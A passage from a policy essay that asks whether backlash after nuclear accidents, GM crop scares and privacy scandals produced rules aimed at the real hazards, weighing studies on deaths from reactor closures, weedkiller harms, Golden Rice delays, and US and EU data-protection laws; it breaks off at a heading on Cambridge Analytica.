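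Even so, a small fraction of 318 million life-years would be a large loss compared with Chernobyl's. Most forecasts of the accident's eventual death toll run from about 4,000 to 60,000, and Greenpeace's is about 93,000. If each of those 93,000 people lost 20 years of life, the total would be under 2 million life-years. The loss from the missing reactors would be greater even if it were only 1% of the estimate, or about 3.2 million life-years.

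### Were the reactors coming anyway?

American nuclear power was in trouble well before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and they ordered none between 1979 and Chernobyl. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards, so many planned plants were no longer needed. Construction costs had roughly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972, even among those finished before Three Mile Island.

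This makes the American part of the Chernobyl estimate especially doubtful. It assumes that the country would have built 173 more reactors, although nobody had ordered a new one for eight years. The reactors that opened in the early 1980s were the last of those ordered before 1974, and that backlog was running out regardless of Chernobyl. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a commentary on the study, nevertheless interprets the study's charts as showing that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States.

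Factors other than public backlash may also have slowed nuclear power elsewhere. According to a research summary from IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University, by the 1990s the world had run out of large, rich countries with fast-growing electricity demand and no nuclear power. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats the accident as just one factor in the slowdown.

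However, the cost and backlash explanations overlap. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that local opposition raised the price of nuclear power. Opponents could protest after a plant was approved, and regulators often changed the requirements during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* describes this conflict between safety and cost as the central tension in the American industry's history.

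Some of the resulting delays were very long. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* notes that Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee started up in 2016, 43 years after construction began. China has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, according to Makarin and colleagues. Wages and experience explain some of that difference, but politics very likely explains some of it too. The backlash probably prevented a fair number of reactors, though far fewer than 389, mostly by making them slower and more expensive to build.

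### Coal's interest in the accident

Makarin and colleagues are more convincing about who took advantage of the fear. They compared 381 fossil-fuel companies that had donated to American political campaigns with other firms. In the election cycle of the accident, the fossil-fuel companies' donations rose by about 40% relative to the others, though this result is only weakly significant and could be partly chance. After Fukushima, the relative increase was about 145%.

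Before Chernobyl, members of Congress did not vote against nuclear power more often when they received more fossil-fuel money. Afterwards they did, and the change was largest on bills that passed or failed by a narrow margin. This does not prove that the money bought votes, because fossil-fuel companies may have given more to members who were already turning against nuclear power.

The researchers found that British members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions made many more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl than other members did, yet showed no new interest in hospitals, clean water or health. Of the anti-nuclear speeches in the data, 10% mentioned Chernobyl and 43% mentioned coal. The speeches are a good example of bootleggers joining Baptists. But Parliament hardly ever voted on nuclear power in those years, and nobody has shown that the speeches stopped any reactor.

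### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had 37 reactors running when the tsunami struck and none by May 2012. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, and household electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) investigated whether people died because they used less heating.

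They compared 21 large cities month by month from 2007 to 2014, using the fact that electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others. The price rose by 33% in Hokkaido, which had relied on nuclear power for 44% of its electricity, and by 15% in Chugoku, which had relied on it for 3%. Households used about 3% less electricity for every 10% increase in price, and freezing weather killed more people when electricity was expensive, mostly through heart disease and strokes. The researchers estimated 1,280 extra deaths in these cities over four years. Because the cities hold 28% of Japan's population, the researchers scaled this up to more than 4,500 for the whole country.

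In the 2019 abstract, Neidell and colleagues suggested that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself, and they concluded that stopping them had done more harm than good. The revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, has the same estimates and still makes the comparison in its text, but not in its abstract. The researchers removed the statement about more harm than good and now present the deaths as evidence of a neglected health benefit of nuclear power. They also added that a meltdown can be catastrophic, that Fukushima's low radiation toll does not guarantee a low toll in the next accident, and that evacuation, clean-up and waste have serious costs.

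The revised version is easier to defend. The accident's own toll was about 1,360 (130 projected deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation). That is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the cities studied, so the claim in the first abstract depends on scaling up to places with different weather and heating. The effect appeared only below freezing, and Sapporo, Hokkaido's largest city, has about 2,000 hours a year that cold, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region. Many northern homes also heat with kerosene, though the result held with either of the two northern regions left out. The estimate excludes deaths from the extra air pollution, so the true toll of the shutdown could be higher.

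A more basic problem with the original comparison is that closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. The deaths from higher prices should therefore be compared with the expected deaths from another meltdown, not with the deaths from Fukushima.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. Gerhard Schröder's government had already negotiated a complete phase-out around 2000, but Angela Merkel's government then extended the reactors' lives. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people protested across the country, and Merkel returned to a version of Schröder's timetable. The backlash therefore determined when Germany acted, but most of the policy came from a much longer dispute.

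*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) studies the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, to estimate each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimates the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner put the toll at 1,100 additional deaths a year (*German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*).

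This harm was invisible because German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, even as renewable capacity more than doubled. The extra deaths are among people who would have breathed cleaner air if renewables had replaced coal instead of nuclear power. In 2015, more than 81% of German residents supported the nuclear phase-out.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The later journal version of Jarvis and colleagues' paper puts the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, well below the first figure. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, or roughly 500 a year. The model also takes the growth of wind and solar power as given. Supporters of the phase-out reply that it was part of the same political bargain as the subsidies for renewables, and that Germany might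 have built fewer wind farms if it had kept its reactors. That is possible, but the effect would have to be large to offset hundreds of deaths a year.

### How bad would an accident have to be?

A closure saves lives only if

*p* × *D* > *d*

where *p* is the chance of a meltdown in one reactor-year, *D* is the number of people it would kill, and *d* is the number who die each year because of whatever replaces the reactor. Past accidents suggest that *p* is about 1 in 3,000. In Japan, 4,500 deaths over four years and 37 reactors make *d* about 30, so a meltdown would have to kill around 90,000 people for the shutdown to break even. In Germany, 1,100 deaths a year and ten reactors make *d* about 110, and the break-even point is 330,000. Pineda and colleagues' lower estimate would still put it above 100,000.

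Germany's closures therefore fail this test even with Greenpeace's figure for Chernobyl, while Japan's would roughly break even. Japan's reactors may also have been unusually dangerous. In 2008 the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but it did not strengthen the defences. If the risk in Japan was three times the world average, the break-even point falls to 30,000 deaths, within the range of forecasts for Chernobyl. A temporary shutdown to check every plant for the same weakness was reasonable. Keeping nearly all of them closed for years is harder to justify, because higher walls and protected back-up generators would have dealt with the cause directly. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and came through safely, largely because it stood on higher ground.

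Defenders of closures can fairly object that deaths are only part of the harm. Chernobyl forced some 350,000 people from their homes, and Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991. The accident also led Britain to restrict sales from almost 10,000 farms, in some cases until 2012. Fukushima could have been far worse. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people might have to leave an area reaching as far as Tokyo. Three accidents are also a poor basis for estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe, and none of them involved war, which can threaten nuclear plants too. In 2022 Russian troops seized Europe's largest nuclear plant, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine.

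Waste and nuclear weapons are weaker reasons to close a reactor that already exists. The United States still has no permanent store for its used fuel, but closing a reactor only prevents new waste and does not remove the old. Civilian nuclear programmes can help a country build a bomb. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. That is a good argument for inspections and careful exports, but it has little to do with closing power stations in Germany, which already accepted international inspections.

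Closures do well on the first three of the five questions but poorly on the fourth. A meltdown is the worst accident a nuclear plant can have, and a reactor that is not running is much less likely to have one. But people still need electricity, and many leading environmentalists of the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary measure. Coal smoke was the larger hazard, and the backlash left it alone. Refusing to build new reactors did not remove the risk of accidents either, because democracies kept their old ones running for longer. Makarin and colleagues cite engineering estimates of 1,000 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years for older designs and 3 to 60 for newer ones. The record of real accidents suggests that such estimates are too optimistic, but newer designs are very likely safer.

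### The American reversal

American support for nuclear power has since risen, from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, according to Gallup. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors and required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The government aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

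Faster decisions are a sensible response to a process that used to take six or seven years before construction could begin. But the reversal could also weaken the training, inspections and reporting that made running reactors safer. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a specific reason, and a regulator who fears dismissal may hesitate to shut a plant like Peach Bottom. Licensing reform may also do less for construction than its supporters hope. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, had their licences by 2012, when the estimated cost was about $14 billion. By the time the second opened in 2024, the cost had passed $30 billion.

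## Did the rules on genetically modified crops address what the crops could do?

Scientists usually make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting a gene from another species into a plant. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Most early varieties either survived a weedkiller that killed the plants around them or made their own insecticide. European governments responded by demanding more safety checks and refusing most of the new products, much as many had done with nuclear power.

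European regulators closely examined whether an inserted gene made food dangerous. That was a reasonable worry in the 1990s, but the risk has turned out to be small. The regulators did much less about the weedkillers that farmers spray on these crops, though the weedkillers now look like the larger hazard.

### From mad cows to butterflies

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. Ministers had spent years telling the public that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, had offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. A few months after the announcement, the first American GM soybeans reached Europe, mixed with ordinary beans and without labels. The soybeans had nothing to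 do with BSE, but people had good reason to doubt officials who vouched for a new food.

Two experiments then gave the public something specific to fear. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes, which were not on the market, contained a snowdrop gene for a protein that harms insects. The institute suspended him, which looked to many people like another cover-up. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded that the experiment had too few rats and poorly matched diets, but *The Lancet* published part of the work.

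In May 1999 the entomologist John Losey and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from insect-resistant maize and fed them to monarch butterfly caterpillars. After four days 44% of the caterpillars had died, compared with none of those that ate leaves with ordinary pollen. Field studies published in 2001 found that caterpillars rarely encounter enough of this pollen to be harmed, except pollen from one variety that few farmers grew.

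GM crops may have hurt monarchs in a less visible way. They let farmers spray weedkiller over a growing crop, which also killed the milkweed in the field, the only food monarch caterpillars eat. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that the American Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Scientists still dispute how much of the butterflies' decline this explains.

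By early 1999, British newspapers were running stories about "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients. This was a good example of an availability cascade. That June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law had ordered a moratorium. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

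The stricter rules began with Directive 2001/18. Before selling a GM organism, a company must have its risks to health and the environment assessed and get an authorisation. The company must then label, trace and monitor the product. An earlier directive from 1990, six years before the BSE announcement, had already singled out genetic modification. So on the first of the five questions, the backlash affected how strict the European rules were, but it did not determine what triggered them.

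### One trait, three sets of rules

The directive applies to a plant because of the process used to make it. *Regulatory hurdles for genome editing* quotes the lawyer Ludwig Krämer, who explains that the directive is concerned with how a result is obtained, not with the organism itself. A product-based rule depends on what the finished plant does. Canada takes this approach and assesses plants with new traits whether or not they were genetically engineered. Lawmakers face a similar choice over whether to regulate AI models by the computing power used to train them or by what the models can do.

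Tolerance to imidazolinones, a family of weedkillers, shows the difference. These chemicals kill a plant by blocking an enzyme it needs to make certain amino acids. A small change in the gene for that enzyme lets a crop survive, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

The chemical company BASF has sold this trait in crops made in two ways. Scientists made a soybean called BPS-CV127-9 by inserting a gene from thale cress, a small weed. BASF applied for European approval in 2009. The European Food Safety Authority published a 30-page assessment (EFSA, 2014), and in 2015 the EU authorised the soybean for import and processing, with GM labelling (EUR-Lex). For Clearfield oilseed rape, breeders exposed plant cells to an agent that causes random mutations, kept the cells that tolerated the weedkiller, and grew plants from them. The directive exempts older kinds of mutation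 breeding, so Clearfield rape reached French fields with no risk assessment, GM label or monitoring.

In 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other groups challenged this exemption in court. They argued that herbicide-tolerant plants can harm health and the environment however breeders make them. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* suggests that their real question was whether the law should treat such a crop differently depending on how it was developed. But under the directive, they could get the crops regulated only by showing that the crops counted as GM organisms.

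According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), all plants from mutation breeding are GM organisms, but those made by techniques with a long safety record are exempt from the GM rules. Plants made by newer techniques, such as gene editing, are not exempt. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place and can reproduce a mutation that breeders might have found by luck.

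| How breeders obtain the tolerance | What the farmer can do | EU treatment after the 2018 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a gene from another species | Spray the weedkiller over the crop | Risk assessment, authorisation, GM label, monitoring |
| Cause random mutations and select survivors | Spray the weedkiller over the crop | None of these, though France's highest administrative court disagreed about some plants until 2024 |
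| Edit the plant's own gene | Spray the weedkiller over the crop | Risk assessment, authorisation, GM label, monitoring |

*Product, not process!* calls such results bizarre. The Court had two reasons for its decision: direct changes to DNA can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and the new techniques produce new varieties much faster than the old ones. The second reason is fair, because regulators have less time to notice a mistake if breeders release hundreds of varieties in a few years. A process rule also covers effects that nobody thought to list. But neither of the Court's reasons explains why spraying a weedkiller on an edited plant would be more dangerous than spraying it on a randomly mutated one.

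France then spent six years working out what the ruling meant for Clearfield. In 2020 its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, decided that mutating cells in a dish was too new to qualify for the exemption, and the government proposed removing the affected varieties from its seed catalogue. In *Questions Regarding the Implementation of EU Mutagenesis Ruling in France* (2020), the German government scientists Bartsch, Ehlers and colleagues called the scientific reasoning questionable and enforcement probably impossible. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) that working in a dish does not by itself remove the exemption.

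In its final decision, the Conseil d'État (2024) accepted this but ordered the state to pay €50,000 because the state still had no system for tracing herbicide-tolerant seed. The government had also promised a field experiment on how such crops affect water. It advertised twice for researchers to run the experiment, but nobody applied.

Meanwhile, these crops had spread. By 2017, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered about 160,000 hectares, or 27% of France's sunflower area, according to *Use of herbicide-tolerant varieties in France* by ANSES, the French food and environmental safety agency. The agency had seen no harmful effects but said the data were too poor for a proper risk assessment. Its 2021 update, *What are the health issues and environmental challenges presented by herbicide-tolerant varieties?*, found more intense herbicide use on the tolerant plots and a greater risk of resistant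 weeds. Preliminary results also suggested that the chemicals used on ordinary sunflower plots were worse for farmers' health and for aquatic life, which is a reason not to judge a weedkiller only by the amount used.

### Is the food safe?

The US National Academies of Sciences published the most thorough review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, in 2016. Its committee read more than 900 studies and compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten much less. The trends showed no sign that GM food had caused more cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier than conventional ones, and it recommended regulating crops by their traits instead of by how they were made.

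Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six committee members had financial conflicts of interest that the Academies had not disclosed. That is a fair criticism of the Academies, but regulators in Europe and elsewhere have reached similar conclusions about the crops they have approved. Comparing whole countries would also miss a small effect or one that takes many decades to appear.

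Europeans in 1998 did not have this evidence, and a transferred gene can be dangerous. In 1996 researchers working with the seed company Pioneer reported that a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene would trigger nut allergies, and the company dropped it. Testing new proteins before sale was a sensible response to a real risk. The moratorium is harder to defend because it held up all new crops regardless of their assessment results.

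An unsafe inserted gene was among the largest hazards that specialists could reasonably suspect in the late 1990s, but not by the time of the 2018 ruling.

### Weedkiller, weeds and babies

Most of the GM soybeans, maize and cotton in the Americas tolerate glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto first sold as Roundup. Farmers liked these crops because one cheap chemical replaced several others and saved them from ploughing to kill weeds. But if everyone uses the same weedkiller every year, the few weeds that survive it take over. More than 50 weed species now have glyphosate-resistant populations. The National Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem, and farmers have responded by using higher doses and older chemicals.

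The effect of genetic modification on total pesticide use depends on the crop. Edward Perry and colleagues studied American farms from 1998 to 2011 and found that growers of glyphosate-tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide than other soybean growers, while growers of glyphosate-tolerant maize used about as much as other maize growers. Growers of insect-resistant maize used 11% less insecticide. A rule that puts all these plants in one category doesn't distinguish crops that reduce spraying from crops that increase it.

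Two studies link the spread of glyphosate-tolerant crops to the health of newborn babies. In *Down the River* (2023), Mateus Dias, Rudi Rocha and Rodrigo Soares examined Brazil, where GM soybeans spread quickly after the government legalised them in the early 2000s. Places with much to gain from GM soybeans may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers studied towns downstream of them, which received the run-off. Infant mortality in these towns rose by about 5%, equivalent to 503 extra deaths a year. The effect was stronger where more rain fell in the spraying season and where soil erodes easily, which is consistent with water carrying the glyphosate.

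*Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health* (Reynier and Rubin, 2025) compared births in rural American counties whose soil and climate suited GM crops with births in less suitable rural counties, before and after 1996. The new seeds and weedkiller reduced average birthweight by roughly 30 grams and shortened pregnancies slightly. The effect on birthweight was 12 times as large for the babies expected to be lightest as for those expected to be heaviest.

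Neither study measured how much glyphosate the mothers absorbed, and neither can completely separate its effects from those of other changes on farms when the seeds arrived. EFSA reviewed glyphosate in 2023 and found no critical area of concern, and the EU then renewed its approval for ten years. But much of the evidence in such reviews comes from laboratory animals, while these studies observed large human populations. The evidence is not conclusive, but the risk deserves to be taken seriously because both studies found harm, using different research designs in different countries.

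The approval rules partly addressed the crops' effects on wildlife. Directive 2001/18 requires assessors to consider how a GM crop changes farming methods. In trials across more than 200 British fields, researchers planted half of each field with a herbicide-tolerant crop and half with an ordinary one. In 2003 they reported that the GM beet and spring rape left fewer weeds and insects for birds to eat than the ordinary crops did, while the GM maize left more weeds. The government then refused to allow the beet and rape. The trials are probably the best thing the European backlash produced, because they tested the crops as farmers would actually use them.

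The rules missed the harm to babies. Regulators in Europe and the Americas generally assess the plant under one set of laws and the weedkiller under another, and neither process measured their combined effect on people living downstream. The EU buys millions of tonnes of soybeans a year, much of it from Brazil. When it authorises a GM soybean for import, it assesses whether the beans are safe for people, animals and ecosystems in Europe, but not how growing them affects drinking water in Brazil.

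Lawmakers in 2001 can't fairly be blamed for missing the infant deaths, since most experts then considered glyphosate one of the safer weedkillers. They could have foreseen resistant weeds, though, because researchers had found glyphosate-resistant ryegrass in Australia in 1996. On the third question, the rules directly address the danger of an unsafe new protein, but they cover the danger from spraying only when the plant counts as a GM organism.

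### Golden Rice and the cost of waiting

A GM crop can also prevent deaths. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind every year from a lack of vitamin A, and that half of them die within a year. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had made Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene that the body turns into vitamin A, but more than two decades later hardly anyone eats it.

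In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India alone had lost at least 1.4 million life-years to the delay since 2002. They also calculated that, if waiting was a rational choice, the Indian government must have believed the rice's dangers were equivalent to at least $199 million a year. They attributed this amount largely to the influence of opponents.

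The estimate assumes a modest benefit from the rice. Spread over a decade, it comes to about 140,000 life-years a year, or 6% of the 2.3 million healthy life-years that Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated India loses annually to vitamin A deficiency. The weak assumption is that farmers could have been growing Golden Rice in 2002. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and researchers did not announce a much richer one until 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the main obstacle was agronomic, since the version then in field trials yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. If they are right, the $199 million a year mostly reflects the fact that the rice was not ready for farmers.

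Critics also point out that other remedies work. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, while the government handed out vitamin capsules and fortified food. Nobody has yet shown that growing the rice reduces deficiency in a whole population.

Opponents and regulators still caused some of the delay. Activists destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, and developers had to assemble years of safety data that no one requires for conventionally bred rice. If these obstacles account for even a tenth of the estimate, India lost 140,000 life-years because of them.

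In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine, after a petition by the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others. The judges cited the lack of scientific agreement on safety and ordered a halt until the government could prove that the crops were safe. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had all found the rice safe to eat. The delay harms children who get too little vitamin A, which the rice was designed to provide, so waiting for more proof is harder to justify than it would be if waiting were harmless.

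The fourth question, whether total harm is lower, is therefore hard to answer with one number. Europe's refusal to grow glyphosate-tolerant crops may have spared European babies some of the harm in the American study, although nobody wrote the rules for that purpose and European farmers spray glyphosate anyway. Refusing insect-resistant crops probably meant using more insecticide. If European attitudes contributed to losses abroad, those losses were the largest. Zambia, for example, rejected American food aid containing GM maize during a famine in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. The net effect on health was probably small for Europeans, in either direction, but more likely negative for the world as a whole, mainly because of Golden Rice.

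### Whose seeds, and whose choice?

Many opponents would say that counting deaths doesn't address what they object to. Companies patent GM traits, and American farmers who buy the seed usually sign contracts that forbid saving part of the harvest to replant. Monsanto sold both the glyphosate-tolerant seed and the glyphosate. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the price of GM seed rose 463% between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers got for their crops rose 56%. The seeds also became more useful, but a farmer with few suppliers has reason to worry.

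The approval rules may have increased corporate control of GM crops. A 2011 industry-funded survey put the average cost of bringing a GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. Large companies can afford that, but a university or a small breeder usually can't. Golden Rice is an exception to corporate control, since its inventors arranged free licences for poor farmers, who may save and replant the seed. People who object to corporate control would therefore do better to campaign for changes to patent and competition law than for longer safety tests.

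Consumer choice is a stronger argument for European policy. People may want to avoid GM food for religious reasons or because they dislike the companies that sell it, and labels let them do so whatever the National Academies conclude. But the EU does not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so Europeans who avoid GM food may still be eating chicken raised on GM soybeans from Brazil.

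### The new European rules

The EU partly changed its approach in 2026. On 17 June the European Parliament approved a regulation on new genomic techniques, the EU's term for methods such as gene editing. The regulation entered into force on 16 July, but edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to specify what evidence developers must supply.

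The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of edited plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have checked this, the law treats the plants almost like ordinary ones. Seed bags must carry a label, but the food need not, and organic farmers may not use these plants. Category 2 covers edited plants with more complex changes. These still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GM label, and national governments may ban their cultivation. The old law still applies to plants that contain genes from species they could not cross with.

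The two food safety agencies disagreed about the boundary. ANSES (2024) questioned the scientific basis for treating category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones and wanted more attention to their possible risks. EFSA replied that changes of the same type and number already occur through natural mutation and random mutation breeding. EFSA is more convincing about the DNA, but a plant with such changes can still alter how farmers use chemicals.

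Opponents are also unhappy about choice and control. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), they complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Consumers have a real grievance about the loss of food labels. Applicants must declare any patents that cover a category 1 plant, and the Commission must study the effects of patents, but the code of conduct on fair licensing is voluntary. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed.

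The regulation comes closer to targeting the hazard from weedkiller use than the 2001 directive did. EUbusiness reports that, at Parliament's request, plants edited to tolerate a herbicide or produce an insecticide cannot enter category 1. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), which contains the text Parliament approved, explains that badly managed herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique".

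That reasoning also applies to Clearfield, but the regulation covers only plants made with the new techniques. In 2028 a French farmer will still be able to sow Clearfield rape without a GMO assessment, while a rape plant edited to carry the same mutation will need an authorisation, tracing and, in most cases, monitoring. This gap, along with the exposure of people who live near the fields that grow Europe's imported feed, is the main answer to the fifth question, about the hazards the rules leave alone.

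## Did privacy scandals produce rules against the most harmful uses of data?

Misuse of personal data can cause harms ranging from irritating adverts to murder. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that identity theft affected about 24 million Americans in 2021 and cost $16.4 billion. Stalkers use personal data to find far fewer people, but some of those people are killed. Governments can also use personal data to find their critics.

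Privacy scandals have led to some useful rules against these harms, but more often the resulting rules restricted one kind of record or made companies ask for consent. For decades American law did little about data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they have never dealt with. Their customers have included stalkers, fraudsters and government agencies.

### A judge's videos and an actress's address

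In September 1987 the US Senate was considering Robert Bork for the Supreme Court. According to EBSCO's *Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA)*, the journalist Michael Dolan learned that Bork saw no implied right to privacy in the Constitution. Dolan got Bork's rental history from a video shop and wrote about it in the *Washington City Paper*. The films were unremarkable, and many were by Hitchcock or starred Cary Grant. EPIC's *Video Privacy Protection Act*, a history by a privacy group, suggests that the article frightened politicians more than it embarrassed Bork.

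Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. It forbids video shops from revealing customers' rentals without their consent, and customers can sue for at least $2,500. An early version of the bill also covered library loans, but Congress dropped that part after the FBI objected. For about 15 years, federal law protected Americans' video rentals better than their medical records, until national privacy rules for medical records took effect in 2003.

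People have continued to use the act since video moved online. Brooklyn Law School's *The VPPA Gets Dragged Into Overtime* describes lawsuits under it against the National Football League and the National Basketball Association over online video. According to an article in The Conversation, Congress stripped away much of the act after lobbying by Netflix. That seems too strong, because the amendment let customers consent online and in advance but still required their consent.

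The second law, the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, followed a murder. In 1989 a stalker shot and killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her front door. She had kept her address out of public listings, but the stalker's private investigator got it from California's motor vehicle records. A U.S. Department of Justice brief notes that Congress heard about her murder and about businesses that used drivers' records for marketing lists. The Act bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing names and addresses except for listed purposes. EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* says a later amendment made states get a driver's permission before selling the record to marketers.

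The State of Maryland's *Federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* lists the permitted purposes, beginning with car safety, theft and recalls. But the list also includes use by licensed private investigators, if they are working for another purpose on the list. A department has little way to check what an investigator tells it.

The 1994 act dealt with a real cause of Schaeffer's death, but it covered only one source of addresses. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire killed Amy Boyer after the company Docusearch sold him her social security number and workplace address. In 2020 a gunman who had compiled a file on the federal judge Esther Salas killed her son at the family's home. Congress then passed a law that lets federal judges and their families have their addresses removed from brokers' sites, but it covers no one else. In June 2025 a gunman murdered the Minnesota legislator Melissa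 Hortman and her husband. According to court documents, the suspect's notebooks listed 11 websites that sell or publish personal details. The 1994 act may have prevented some attacks, but nobody has measured how many.

### The GDPR before and after Snowden

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every way companies use personal data. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, 17 months before Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's access to data held by Google, Facebook and other companies.

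Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, describes how close companies had come to weakening the proposal. By May 2013 the European Parliament's lead committee had more than 3,000 amendments to consider, and Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member in charge of the text, feared that Parliament would weaken existing law. Just before the leaks, the justice commissioner promised only that protection would not fall below its 1995 level. After the leaks, coverage of internet privacy in leading newspapers tripled, and conservative members who had been sympathetic to business began asking for a clause against NSA surveillance. In March 2014 Parliament approved a strong version with 621 votes in favour.

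The text itself changed less than the politics:

| | Proposal of January 2012 | Final law of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 2% of a company's worldwide revenue | 4%, or €20 million if that is more |
| Consent | Explicit | Unambiguous, but explicit for sensitive data such as health |
| Reporting a breach to the regulator | Within 24 hours where feasible | Within 72 hours where feasible |
| Handing data to foreign authorities | No specific clause | A limited restriction |

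The higher fines are partly due to Snowden's disclosures, since Parliament asked for 5% after them. The clause in the last row is the clearest response to him, but it had already appeared in a draft that leaked in 2011. The Commission removed it before publication after American officials lobbied against it. The final law was weaker than the proposal on consent and breach reporting.

The political scientist Timo Seidl and a co-author similarly credit data protection advocates inside the Commission with the drafting, and Snowden with preventing the draft from being weakened. Campaigners who took part say much the same in EDRi's *The four year battle for the protection of your data* (2018). The lead committee had not yet voted when the leaks appeared, so nobody can know how far it would have weakened the law without them. Still, on the first of the five questions, the scandal seems to have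 protected the GDPR's content but contributed little to it.

The rescue is a little odd because Snowden's subject was surveillance by governments, and the GDPR exempts national security.

### Cambridge Analytica and a ballot in California

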